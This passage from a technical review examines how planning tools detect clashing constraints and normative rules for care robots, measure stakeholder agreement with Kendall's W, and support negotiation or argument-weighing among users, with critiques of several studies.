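For any two of the three limits, some plan satisfies both, but no plan satisfies all three. A tool that only checks limits in pairs would miss this conflict, however many measures it covered.

### Finding a smallest clashing set

To find such a clash, a tool needs a model of how the measures depend on each other. With $L$ for the length of the route in metres, $t$ for the time in seconds and $E$ for the energy in watt-hours, the model here is

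$$L \in \{900,\ 1200\}, \qquad E = L\left(0.01 + 0.02\,\frac{L}{t}\right)$$

and the three limits are $t \le 600$, $E \le 45$ and $L \ne 900$. A constraint solver searches for values that satisfy everything and, if there are none, reports that the problem is unsatisfiable. A planner can reach the same conclusion by ruling out every possible plan. If it merely runs out of time, it has proved nothing.

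"No plan exists" is not much help to a group with 30 constraints. They need to know which ones clash. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) gives the standard definition. If $B$ contains the background facts and $C$ the constraints, a minimal unsatisfiable subset $C^*$ of $C$ meets two conditions:

- $B \cup C^*$ has no solution.
- $B \cup (C^* \setminus \{c\})$ has a solution for every constraint $c$ in $C^*$.

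The constraints in the set cannot all be met, but dropping any one of them removes that conflict. The deadline, the energy limit and the loading-bay ban form such a set.

The simplest way to find a conflict is to remove constraints one at a time and solve again after each removal. *Leveraging Conflicting Constraints in Solving Vehicle Routing Problems* (2021) describes this method before pointing to faster ones. Suppose the safety expert's limit of 1 m/s also applies to the delivery.

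1. Without the deadline, a plan exists, so the deadline goes back in.
2. Without the energy limit, there is still no plan, so the energy limit stays out.
3. Without the loading-bay ban as well, there is still no plan, because even the shortcut takes 15 minutes at 1 m/s. The ban stays out.
4. Without the speed limit as well, a plan exists, so the speed limit goes back in.

The tool returns the deadline and the speed limit. If it had tried removing the speed limit first, it would have returned the other set, which has three constraints. Both sets are minimal, although one is larger, and both include the deadline. *Improving MUC extraction thanks to local search* (2013) notes that such sets can overlap, and that finding even one can take a lot of computation in the worst case. A group that sees only one set may resolve that conflict and then find that still no plan meets all the constraints.

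It therefore helps to list the possible repairs as well. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) calls a smallest repair a minimal correction set, meaning a set of goals whose removal makes the task solvable when removing only some of them would not. Each one must include at least one member of every clashing set. The delivery has three:

- Drop the deadline.
- Drop the speed limit and the energy limit.
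- Drop the speed limit and the loading-bay ban.

This gives the group more to discuss than the clashing sets do, because it shows that giving up the deadline is the only repair that requires just one concession. It doesn't show which repair is best, since the deadline may matter more than all the other limits combined.

An apparent conflict can also come from a mistake in how the constraints were written. In *From Errors to Proofs*, a language model translates a problem into constraints and, when they conflict, has to decide whether one of the named constraints misstates the problem or the problem has no solution. People should also check for mistakes first, because a misplaced decimal point in the robot's energy use would produce the same report as a real conflict.

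Explaining why a planning problem has no solution gets harder when time and quantities are involved, because there are many ways to relax the problem. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) suggests relaxing only the constraints that the user added. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) narrows the explanation further by reporting only conflicts that involve the latest change. For example, if a delivery was possible yesterday and the safety expert banned the loading bay today, the explanation should include the ban.

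Sometimes a plan exists only if other people cooperate, for example by leaving a door open. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014) explains these cases with a game in which the user plays the robot against an adversarial environment. When the user attempts a forbidden move, the tool shows the part of the specification that rules it out.

### Rules with exceptions

Many demands don't fit the form "at least" or "at most". A care worker might want a robot to open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. SLEEC is a language for writing such rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. It is close to ordinary English so that lawyers, ethicists, clinicians and users can read and write the rules. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues,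 2023) presents a framework for defining the rules, checking that they are consistent and verifying that an agent follows them.

A rule has the form "when X then Y unless Z". X is an event, such as a request, and can include a condition the robot can check, such as whether the user is dressed. Y is something the robot must or must not do, often within a stated time. Z is an exception, which can have its own response. Each rule constrains the timing and order of the robot's actions.

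Exceptions can have exceptions. In a rule discussed in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed, but opens them even then if the user is highly distressed. The paper warns against translating "unless" as a logical "or", as earlier work did. The rule would then be satisfied if the curtains are open, the user is undressed, or the user is highly distressed. A highly distressed user would satisfy it whatever the robot does, so the rule would no longer require the robot to open the curtains. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues describe a version of SLEEC in which the last exception that applies determines the response.

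Rules like these can clash in ways that are hard to see by reading them. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines several faults, including the three below. The curtain examples come from that paper, and the smoke alarm example from Calinescu and colleagues.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Whenever the rule applies, the robot has to break some rule | One rule says to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request if the user is dressed. Another forbids opening them for 40 minutes after any request. |
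| Situational conflict | In some situations, but not necessarily all, the rule leaves the robot unable to obey every rule | A person who has fallen refuses help, and then the smoke alarm goes off. |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would not allow any new behaviour | One rule says to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request if the user is dressed. Two others already make the robot signal at once and open them within 20 minutes of the signal. |

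### The fall and the smoke alarm

The robot in the smoke alarm example is ALMI, a prototype that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One of its rules requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but if the person does not agree, the robot must not call for four minutes.

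Suppose someone falls at 12:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The first rule requires a call by 12:03, but the second forbids one until 12:04. If the alarm sounded at 12:03 instead, the rules would not conflict, because the robot could wait until 12:04 and still call by 12:05.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, since the two-minute deadline always ends after the ban does. It also weakens the person's refusal, because after one minute no rule stops the robot from calling against their wishes, even if there is no fire. An exception for fire would be more precise, but SLEEC checks exceptions when the rule is triggered, here at the fall, so an alarm a minute later would not activate the exception. However, in their outline of how the robot would enforce the rules, the alarm takes priority over the ban.

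The same rules have a more serious fault. An unconscious person can't agree, so the robot isn't allowed to call for help when they need it most. This is over-restrictiveness, where the rules prevent something the system is supposed to do. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive and does not agree. The robot therefore needs a new way to check whether the person is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response. The opposite fault is insufficiency, where the robot can obey every rule and still do something the stakeholders want to prevent.

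### How the checkers work

One method is model checking, which explores the sequences of events that the rules allow. The tool translates the rules into tock-CSP, a formal language in which a "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. A program called FDR then looks for a point at which two rules leave the robot no permitted way to continue. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of events that led there.

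Like comparing limits in pairs, this method of comparing rules in pairs can miss conflicts among three or more. Suppose the robot must call support within five minutes of a fall and open the curtains within five minutes of calling support, but must not open the curtains for ten minutes after a fall. Any two of these rules are compatible, but a fall makes it impossible to obey all three.

Feng and colleagues instead check the whole set of rules at once. Their tool translates each rule into a logical formula about events and times. For example, for every request at time $t$ from a dressed user, the curtains must open at some time $t'$ with $t \le t' \le t + 30$. The tool then uses a solver to check whether a certain kind of history is possible.

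| Fault | History the solver looks for | There is a fault if |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | The rule applies and the robot obeys every rule | None exists |
| Redundancy | The robot breaks this rule and obeys all the others | None exists |
| Over-restrictiveness | The robot obeys every rule and does what the stakeholders want | None exists |
| Insufficiency | The robot obeys every rule and does something they want to prevent | One exists |

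When no such history exists, the solver produces a proof, which the tool uses to highlight the clauses responsible. The highlighting serves the same purpose as a smallest clashing set, but it can point to one deadline within a rule instead of the whole rule.

Situational conflicts are harder to find because the solver must find a history after which every possible future breaks a rule. The tool uses a simpler check, looking for a moment when one rule requires an action but other rules together forbid it for the whole time allowed. Every conflict it finds this way is real, but it can miss those that arise through a chain of responses.

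The order of repairs matters because an unresolved conflict can make necessary rules look redundant. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) recommend fixing vacuous conflicts first, then situational conflicts, then insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, and redundancy last. For example, if one rule requires an action after a fall and another forbids it, no history with a fall can obey both. Every other rule about falls then looks redundant, and someone might delete one that the robot needs once the conflict is fixed.

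### What the checkers found

Feng, Townsend and colleagues tested the whole-set method on 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a forest-protection drone and a hospital triage robot. The people who wrote the rules included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and several engineers. They had already reviewed the rules by hand.

| Fault | Number found |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 |
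| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 |
| Insufficiency | 38 |

The counts exclude six further reports of insufficiency that the stakeholders judged irrelevant. Checking each system took less than a minute. The situational conflicts each involved two or three rules and arose only under narrow conditions, which helps explain why the manual review missed them. The stakeholders usually fixed a fault by adding a rule (60 per cent of changes) or refining one (23 per cent), and removed a rule in only 10 per cent.

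The checker found no vacuous conflicts partly because it treats event names as symbols without meaning. If one rule mutes notifications when the battery is low and another sends the user a warning, it treats these as unrelated actions. Feng, Marsso and colleagues used a language model to suggest relations between events and conditions in the same nine systems, such as pairs that can't happen together. A majority of the non-technical stakeholders who reviewed the 103 suggestions accepted only 53, so human review was clearly necessary. Adding these 53 relations revealed 13 new faults, six of them vacuous conflicts.

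They also had a lawyer and a doctor write rules for a robot that supports people with dementia, following a structured procedure but checking the results by hand. The pair wrote 57 rules, in which the tool later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. Another pair used the tool while writing rules for the same robot and finished with 26 rules and no conflicts or redundancies. The comparison is loose because the people were different and the second set was much smaller. In both papers, the stakeholders were also co-authors, although they worked separately from the developers of the tools.

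Stakeholders can do little with a correct diagnosis they can't understand. For two conflicting rules about a fall, the model checker returns a fall, two readings of the emergency level and a series of "tock" events, which mark the passing of time. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain such output and suggest repairs. With this help, two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each fixed all four faulty rules, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. Without it, on a different set of rules, each group fixed two of four before the 25-minute limit. Both groups worked with the language model first, so tiredness may explain some of the difference.

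Showing fewer conditions can also help people resolve conflicts. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) changed the whole-set tool to display only the conditions mentioned in the conflicting rules. For one ALMI conflict, this reduced the number of conditions shown from 15 to three. All four people who tried both versions resolved a conflict faster with the new one, though on a different system.

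### When consent changes during a task

Silva Junior and colleagues applied the whole-set checker to a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The patient can agree to full or partial tracking and can change their mind. Under one rule, the system must not track vital signs outdoors once it has switched to partial tracking. Under another, once outdoor tracking has started, the system must carry it out within 300 seconds.

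Each rule is reasonable, and they conflict only if the patient changes their consent to partial tracking during outdoor monitoring. The system then can neither continue nor stop without breaking a rule. The checker reported this as a situational conflict and named both rules.

Two requirements engineers and the system's engineer then discussed what to do. The system's engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system, so the three agreed to anonymise the data, change how the system transmits it, and remove the rule against outdoor tracking.

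The new rules avoid the conflict by giving up the rule that enforced the patient's choice, and no patient took part in the discussion. The project's records list data-protection regulations as one source of the consent requirement, so someone should have checked whether the group was free to relax it.

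## Measuring disagreement and negotiating it

By this stage, each stakeholder has a set of weights, and the group has a list of constraints that cannot all be met. The group needs to know whether the weights are similar enough to average or whether people should talk first. Wohlrab and Garlan's tool uses Kendall's W to check this, which measures, from 0 to 1, how closely several people's rankings agree. If W is below 0.3, the tool starts a negotiation.

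### How Kendall's W works

The tool ranks each person's objectives by weight, with rank 1 for the most important, and adds up the ranks that each objective received. When everyone agrees, one objective collects all the first places and another all the last places, so the totals are far apart. When people disagree, high and low ranks cancel out and the totals are similar. With $k$ stakeholders, $n$ objectives and a total of $R_i$ for objective $i$,

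$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - \bar{R})^2, \qquad W = \frac{12\,S}{k^2 (n^3 - n)}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average total. The second formula divides $S$ by the largest value it can take, which occurs when all the rankings are identical.

Suppose two stakeholders rank safety first, speed second and energy third, and another ranks speed first, energy second and safety third.

| | Safety | Speed | Energy |
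|---|---|---|---|
| First stakeholder | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second stakeholder | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third stakeholder | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The average total is 6, so $S = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6$ and $W = 72/216 = 0.33$. This group passes, so the tool goes on to average the weights, even though one member ranks last the item that the other two rank first.

### A pass mark that random rankings can beat

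Wohlrab and Garlan describe a W of 0.3 as at least moderate agreement. A formula given by Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, shows how little agreement that can be. It links W to the average rank correlation between pairs of people, $\bar{r}$, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{kW - 1}{k - 1}$$

With three stakeholders, a W of 0.3 means an average correlation of −0.05, so on average, pairs disagree slightly more than they agree. In the example above, the first two stakeholders have a correlation of 1 with each other and −0.5 each with the third, so the average is 0.

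The level of agreement that a given pass mark requires also depends on the size of the group. A W of 0.3 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.40 for two people, 0.13 for five and 0.22 for ten. Two people ranking four objectives can have a W of 0.3 even if one ranks the other's first choice last.

For three people and three objectives, W can take only six values. If the first person's ranking is fixed, there are 36 possible combinations of the other two people's rankings.

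| W | Average correlation | Combinations out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 2 |
| 0.11 | −0.33 | 15 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.44 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 0.78 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three people who ranked the objectives at random would therefore pass in 19 of 36 cases (53 per cent), so the test is a poor way to decide whether a group needs to talk.

Researchers in other fields disagree on what values of W mean. *Development of a nutritional management protocol* counts 0.30 to 0.49 as moderate agreement, as Wohlrab and Garlan do. *Identification of Behavior Change Techniques and Engagement Strategies* calls 0.3 weak and 0.5 moderate. *Development and analysis of quality assessment tools* says there is no universal interpretation and accepts only values above 0.5.

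The Friedman test, which checks whether the rankings could be unrelated, gives a stricter answer. Its statistic is W multiplied by $k(n-1)$. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values for the Friedman Test* gives 6.000 as the 5 per cent threshold for three people and three objectives. Here $k(n-1)$ is also 6, so only a W of 1, complete unanimity, is significant. For ten people the threshold is 6.200, or a W of 0.31, so the published pass mark would be about right for a group that size if the aim were only to rule out chance.

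A significant result isn't enough for a planner, though, because one stakeholder can still disagree with the rest. Legendre's paper, which is about ecology, treats species as "judges" that rank sites by how abundant each species is there. In one example with four species, W was 0.44 and significant, yet one species had an average correlation of −0.17 with the others. Legendre tests each judge separately by shuffling that judge's ranks and recalculating W. Three stakeholders are too few for such a test to reveal much, but a tool can still show each person's average correlation with the rest. In the robot example, these are 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5, which shows that the third stakeholder is the one who disagrees.

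A pass mark of 0.5 would also be an improvement for a group of this size. Only two values in the table exceed it, and in both cases either everyone ranks the objectives identically or one person has swapped two neighbouring objectives.

### Rankings leave out strength

The other problem with W is that it doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one objective to another, and no pass mark can fix that. The next table gives invented weights for two groups choosing between the corridor and the detour from the opening example.

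| Group | Weights (safety, speed, energy) | Preferred route | W for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | Detour | 1 |
| | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | Corridor | |
| B | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | Corridor | 0 |
| | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | Corridor | |
| | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 | Corridor | |

The two people in group A rank the objectives identically but want the robot to take different routes. The three in group B want the same route and have almost the same weights, but the small differences between those weights make their rankings form a cycle, which gives them the lowest possible W. The tool would therefore prompt group B to negotiate, but not group A.

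Running the planner with each person's weights and comparing the resulting plans is more useful than calculating an index of disagreement. If the plans are all the same, the group has nothing to negotiate for that task. If they differ, the group can discuss the actual plans.

### Earlier systems for negotiating requirements

Wohlrab and Garlan cite two 1994 systems for negotiating software requirements as predecessors of their tool. Boehm and colleagues' WinWin helps stakeholders understand their conflicts and reach an agreement that suits them all. Robinson and Fickas's Oz automatically detects conflicts, sorts them by type and uses planning techniques to generate compromises. *Requirements Negotiation Using Multi-Criteria Preference* later proposed an eight-step negotiation procedure that, like Wohlrab and Garlan's, explicitly measures each stakeholder's preferences.

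Wohlrab and Garlan say many existing techniques need someone to analyse the stakeholders, their objectives and potential conflicts before negotiation can start. Their tool does part of this analysis. Unlike Oz, it doesn't generate compromises between conflicting constraints, a feature that at least one participant in their study missed.

### Rounds of questions and reasons

The negotiation adapts the Delphi technique, in which people answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. In Wohlrab and Garlan's original 2021 design, stakeholders take part anonymously in three rounds.

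1. Each person answers open questions about their reasons, such as when they think safety is especially important. The others see the answers, and anyone can propose a new objective.
2. Everyone sees the collected comments and which rankings conflict. They can then revise their pairwise comparisons and add further reasons.
3. Anyone who still differs from the group either revises their judgement or explains why they are staying outside the consensus.

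People can also say that they don't know or don't care about an objective, or let another participant vote for them. Without these options, a slider left in the middle could mean either that the person values both objectives equally or that they have no opinion.

The first round is probably the most useful one for the robot's stakeholders. If the safety expert says safety matters most when people are walking in the corridor, and the end user says speed matters most for deliveries before the building opens, they may not disagree. They would need different weights for different times of day, which averaging their general answers could not provide.

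The third round puts more pressure on people outside the majority, because only they have to justify themselves. Someone who is tired of explaining may move towards the group without having changed their mind. Letting people stay outside the majority and record their reason helps, provided the group treats this as a legitimate outcome.

The web tool that Wohlrab and Garlan later built removed most of the anonymity. It shows each stakeholder's preferences as a bar chart, labels each constraint with the role of the person who entered it, and lets people message each other. Anonymity would be hard to keep in a group of three anyway, since a limit justified by crash experiments obviously comes from the safety expert. Knowing who set a limit also helps the group ask about the evidence for it. However, a junior employee may hesitate to contradict a safety expert or a manager by name.

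### Suggested changes

People find it hard to see which change would bring a group into agreement, so the tool calculates some possible changes. It looks for someone whose first choice nobody else shares and works out how far that person would have to move a slider for their second choice to tie with their first. It then recalculates the weights and checks whether W has reached 0.3. It considers changes by only one person at a time.

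A simplified version of this process swaps neighbouring ranks. For example, suppose the energy expert ranks energy, safety, speed; the safety expert ranks safety, energy, speed; and the end user ranks speed, safety, energy. W is then 0.11, and each person could swap their first and second choices.

| Change | New W | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| End user puts safety above speed | 0.44 | Yes |
| Energy expert puts safety above energy | 0.33 | Yes |
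| Safety expert puts energy above safety | 0.11 | No |

Swapping anyone's second and third choices doesn't help either. A single swap works only if it gives safety a second supporter, so the calculation favours whichever objective is already most people's first or second choice.

The size of a swap in ranks is also a poor measure of how much a stakeholder concedes. An end user who gives speed a weight of 0.42 and safety a weight of 0.40 could swap the two and lose almost nothing. If the weights were 0.8 and 0.15, the same swap would mean giving up most of what they wanted.

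According to a message from the tool that Wohlrab and Garlan reproduce, it would be enough for the end user to lower a slider to "strongly prefer" speed over safety, or to persuade either expert to rate their favourite objective no higher than one of the others. By the published formula, none of these changes would be enough. If three people have different first choices and one of them ties their first and second choices but still ranks the third lower, W is at most 0.25, or 0.27 with Legendre's correction for tied ranks. The program may break ties in a fixed order, in which case the result could depend on the order in which it lists the objectives. A designer who reuses the method should check how the program handles ties.

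### Three ways to settle clashing limits

When two constraints conflict, the tool shows both limits, the reasons for them and each person's authority level on the measure concerned. The group then has three options:

- One person drops their own limit.
- The person with the higher authority level decides which limit to keep.
- Both limits stay for now, and the stakeholders negotiate in the chat.

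The tool keeps a record of each limit it removes and links that record to the limit that replaced it, so anyone can later look up what was replaced. If the end user's deadlines become less strict next year, the group can find the safety expert's old speed limit and restore it.

Negotiators can also look for a limit that serves both purposes. Suppose the robot has to travel 600 metres, 100 of them usually crowded. The trip takes 5 minutes at 2 m/s and 10 minutes at 1 m/s. If the robot slows to 1 m/s only where there are people, it takes just under 6 minutes. The end user would probably accept this, and so would the safety expert if the experiments found danger only near people. The tool's form accepts only "at least" and "at most" limits for the whole mission, so the stakeholders would have to think of this solution themselves and record it elsewhere.

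### Fourteen people in the end user's place

Wohlrab and Garlan tested the tool in a think-aloud study, in which people say what they are thinking while they carry out a task. They chose 14 participants who understood complex software systems, several of whom had worked with robot planning before. The group included four university faculty members, six PhD students, two technical staff members or researchers, a researcher working on industrial projects and someone from a business office. The sessions were held by video call and lasted 46 to 84 minutes, with an average of 64.

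Every participant played the end user, following a written description of the role. They entered preferences and constraints, then had to deal with conflicting rankings and the conflict between the two speed limits. The researcher running the session played the other stakeholder in the chat. Afterwards, participants looked for deliberate mistakes in the tool's output, predicted what the tool would do with new input, and answered questions about their experience.

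All 14 participants could read the bar charts without help and could tell whether a chart matched the slider positions. Judging whether a group's rankings agreed was much harder. When the tool classed a set of preferences as concordant, several participants pointed out preferences that differed and thought there might still be something to discuss. Wohlrab and Garlan treat this as evidence that people need the tool's explanations. It may equally show that the participants were right and the tool's threshold for concordance was too low.

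The participants handled the speed conflict in different ways. Most began by negotiating in the chat, and some tried to persuade the safety expert to give way. Others used their authority to keep their own limit and delete the safety expert's. One of them said they were playing the part realistically, because in their experience end users are stubborn about deadlines and will sacrifice safety to meet them. Other participants dropped their own limit, reasoning that a safety expert wouldn't have set one without good cause. One replaced the 2 m/s minimum with a minimum of 1 m/s, so the robot could satisfy both limits only by travelling at exactly 1 m/s.

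Wohlrab and Garlan don't report how many people chose each outcome. But everyone had the same role, numbers and reasons, so the variety shows that whether the robot ended up with a speed limit depended on who played the end user.

One participant objected to deleting someone else's limit. They thought experts might complain or walk away if others overrode them, and wanted a process for compromising and relaxing limits instead. For preferences, some participants looked for the smallest change they could make themselves, since this was easier than persuading someone else to make a larger one. Another suggested that several people could each change their preferences a little, but recognised that this would mean convincing more people.

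In the final questionnaire, 92 per cent thought the tool could be useful for real applications, but 40 per cent said it wasn't easy to use and 27 per cent found it frustrating. These percentages don't all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 14. Thirteen people would be 93 per cent, five or six would be 36 or 43 per cent, and four would be 29 per cent. The 40 and 27 per cent would fit six and four people out of 15, and the 92 per cent would fit 12 out of 13. The discrepancies are small, but they mean the percentages are best read as "nearly everyone", "five or six people" and "about four".

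The participants' suggestions are probably more useful than the ratings. Several said they would struggle to use the tool without a tutorial or someone to guide them. One thought a phone or video call would work better than a chat. A faculty member asked whether some conflicts would need more than two people to resolve, and wanted a separate conversation for each conflict. Another participant wanted to run the system, see how it behaved and then adjust the weights.

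The study provides little evidence about how a real negotiation would go. No participant had to work beside the robot or answer for a missed deadline, and Wohlrab and Garlan expect real stakeholders to defend their positions harder. The main researcher ran the sessions and had played a central part in developing the tool, which may have made participants more polite, although their complaints about usability suggest they weren't very inhibited. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether participants reached a better or quicker agreement with the tool than they would have through ordinary discussion.

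### Authority over the wrong thing

The speed conflict shows a fault in how the tool uses authority levels. The tool looks up who has authority over the measure that a constraint limits, here speed, but doesn't account for the limit's purpose, so an end user can delete a safety rule.

Wohlrab and Garlan assign a high authority level to someone who is particularly knowledgeable about an objective. The end user may know better than anyone how fast deliveries need to be without knowing how fast a robot can safely go. The level also gives a person permission to overrule others, which should have its own setting because it is different from knowledge.

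Deleting the speed limit would still leave the safety expert's other limit, of 2.5 expected collisions per mission, and the planner would reject any fast plan it expected to exceed that limit. But the number of expected collisions is a model's estimate, while the robot can control its speed directly. If the model underestimated collisions at 2 m/s, the robot would no longer have the speed limit to prevent them.

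A better rule would record which objective each limit protects and give the decision to whoever has authority over that objective. The safety expert would then have the higher authority over the 1 m/s limit and the end user over the 2 m/s limit, so neither could delete the other's. The tool would have to send them to negotiate, which most participants chose to do anyway. People might label every limit as a safety limit, so someone independent should check the reasons.

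Limits required by law need more protection than this. In their first paper, Wohlrab and Garlan wrote that criteria mandated by law can't be traded against other preferences. The later tool's rule for settling conflicts makes no exception for them, since it compares only the stakeholders' authority levels. If the 1 m/s limit had come from a regulation, the end user could have removed it in the same way. A tool should lock such limits so that stakeholders can resolve a conflict only by changing the other preference.

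### Letting the robot weigh the arguments

Delphi rounds and chat messages can be too slow for disagreements that arise in the middle of a task. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) propose in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* that the robot weigh the users' arguments itself and choose an option. Their method handles single decisions, such as whether to repeat a test, and doesn't produce weights for a utility function.

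The robot stores each reason as an argument with a base score from 0 to 1. An argument can support or attack another argument or one of the options. The options are also arguments, and they all start with the same base score so that none has an advantage. Some arguments come from the users and others from what the robot observes.

To calculate an argument's final strength, the robot first adds up the strengths of its supporters and subtracts those of its attackers. The result is called $E$, for "energy", though it has nothing to do with the battery. If $\tau$ is the base score, the final strength $\sigma$ is

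$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau - \tau\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \le 0 \\[2ex] \tau + (1-\tau)\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0 \end{cases}$$

Attackers lower an argument's strength towards 0, and supporters raise it towards 1. An argument with no attackers or supporters, or whose attackers and supporters balance, keeps its base score.

In a small example based on the two speed limits, the options are "go fast" and "go slowly", and every base score is 0.5. The deadline supports going fast and attacks going slowly, while the safety experiments do the opposite. With only these two arguments, $E$ is 0 for both options, so they tie at 0.5.

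Then the robot observes that the corridor is empty, which attacks the argument from the experiments. That argument now has an $E$ of −0.5, so its strength falls to $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.25/1.25 = 0.4$. Going fast then has an $E$ of $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$ and a strength of 0.505, against 0.495 for going slowly. If the corridor is crowded instead, the observation supports the argument from the experiments, whose strength rises to 0.6, and going slowly is stronger by the same margin.

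Unlike an authority level, this method accounts for whether a person's reason applies at the time. The safety expert's limit holds in a crowded corridor but gives way in an empty one, without anyone having to delete it.

With only two options in this layout, any argument that supports one option attacks the other with equal strength. The $E$ of one option is therefore the negative of the other's, and the option with the positive $E$ always wins. This means the robot adds up the direct arguments on each side and chooses the larger total, which is another weighted sum. The curved formula affects the choice only by changing how strong those direct arguments are when other arguments support or attack them.

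### A caregiver and a patient who disagree

Civit and colleagues apply the method to a robot that assesses frailty in older people. The robot guides a patient through balance and walking tests and asks them to fill in a questionnaire. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it to get a valid result while the patient would rather stop, or the other way round.

In the first example, the caregiver wants to repeat failed tests because the robot sometimes measures badly and because people deserve a second chance. The patient is short of time, which counts against repeating them. Each of these three arguments has a base score of 0.5, so adding the caregiver's two and subtracting the patient's one gives $E = 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for repeating. Repeating gets a strength of 0.6 and not repeating gets 0.4, so the robot plans to repeat the tests.

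Then the patient loses their balance. This observation supports the warning that they may fall, raising its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. The warning counts against repeating, so $E$ falls to $1.0 - 0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$. Not repeating now scores 0.505 and repeating scores 0.495, so the robot switches to not repeating.

People can also change how much an argument counts. In the second example, the caregiver wants to avoid repeats because too many patients are waiting, and gives this reason a score of 0.9. The patient wants an accurate result and gives that reason a score of 0.7, so the robot decides against repeating. When some appointments are cancelled, the caregiver lowers the 0.9 to 0.6, and repeating wins by 0.505 to 0.495. If two options tie, the robot can ask the users for more input.

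Civit and colleagues also calculated how much each link between arguments affects the outcome when every argument is active. Each link leading directly to an option changed that option's strength by 0.11 to 0.15. Links one step further away changed it by only about 0.01, and a link two steps away had almost no effect. A reason therefore loses most of its influence if the designer makes it support another reason instead of linking it directly to an option. Few patients would realise this when picking their reasons from a list.

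In a test of every combination of active and inactive arguments, the robot chose not to repeat in 92.2 per cent of 128 combinations when the caregiver was against repeating and the patient was for it. When the roles were reversed, it chose not to repeat in 83.2 per cent of 262,144 combinations. These figures describe how the arguments are connected and don't predict what would happen with real patients. Any one of four observations activates the fall warning, so 15 of every 16 combinations include it. The larger set also includes contradictory combinations, in which a patient both has and hasn't reported very bad health.

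Civit and colleagues took their arguments from sessions with healthcare professionals and care recipients, and from observing the tests being carried out. All the decisions are calculated examples. The researchers did not test the method by having a robot settle a real disagreement or by asking a patient and a caregiver whether they would accept its choice. The robot also can't yet explain its decision or interpret reasons given in the user's own words, so people have to choose from prepared arguments before the session starts.

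They note that giving a caregiver's arguments about health a higher base score than a patient's could favour caregivers at the expense of the patient's autonomy, even though it might seem reasonable. Authority levels have the same problem, because whoever knows more about a subject gains the right to decide.

Equal base scores don't protect the patient either. Suppose one test has found a risk of falling and the patient says they don't feel safe. The caregiver wants to repeat the test because the patient may be in poor condition, the robot may have measured badly, and people deserve a second chance. With every base score at 0.5, the fall warning has a strength of 0.6 and the patient's objection 0.5, totaling 1.1. The caregiver's three reasons total 1.5. Repeating the test wins by 0.57 to 0.43, so the robot asks a patient who feels unsafe and is at risk of falling to do it again.

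Giving the fall warning a higher base score does not reliably prevent this. Civit and colleagues found that when the caregiver opposes repeating, a high enough score stops the robot from ever repeating a test while the warning is active. In the example with the frightened patient, even the maximum score of 1 brings the total against repeating only to 1.5, which is a tie. With one more observation on the caregiver's side, such as the patient having been frail at the last assessment, the totals would favour repeating again. A patient's refusal to do a physical test should therefore be a hard constraint that the robot checks before it weighs any arguments.

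## Combining weights that still differ

Negotiation often narrows a disagreement without ending it, and the planner still needs one set of weights. Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei (2023), in *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM*, treat a computed average as a last step, for when discussion has brought people as close as it can or the group is too large to meet. (MCDM stands for multi-criteria decision-making.)

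Suppose two stakeholders, A and B, finish negotiating with these weights.

| | Safety | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.067 | 0.600 | 0.333 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.433 | 0.350 | 0.217 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.351 | 0.372 | 0.277 |

The arithmetic mean adds the two weights for each objective and halves the total. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root. Safety ranks first under the arithmetic mean and speed ranks first under the geometric mean, so the group has to choose between the two methods.

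### Averaging answers or averaging weights

A tool can average people's finished weights, as in the table, or average their comparison matrices and compute one set of weights from the result. AHP researchers call these the aggregation of individual priorities and the aggregation of individual judgments.

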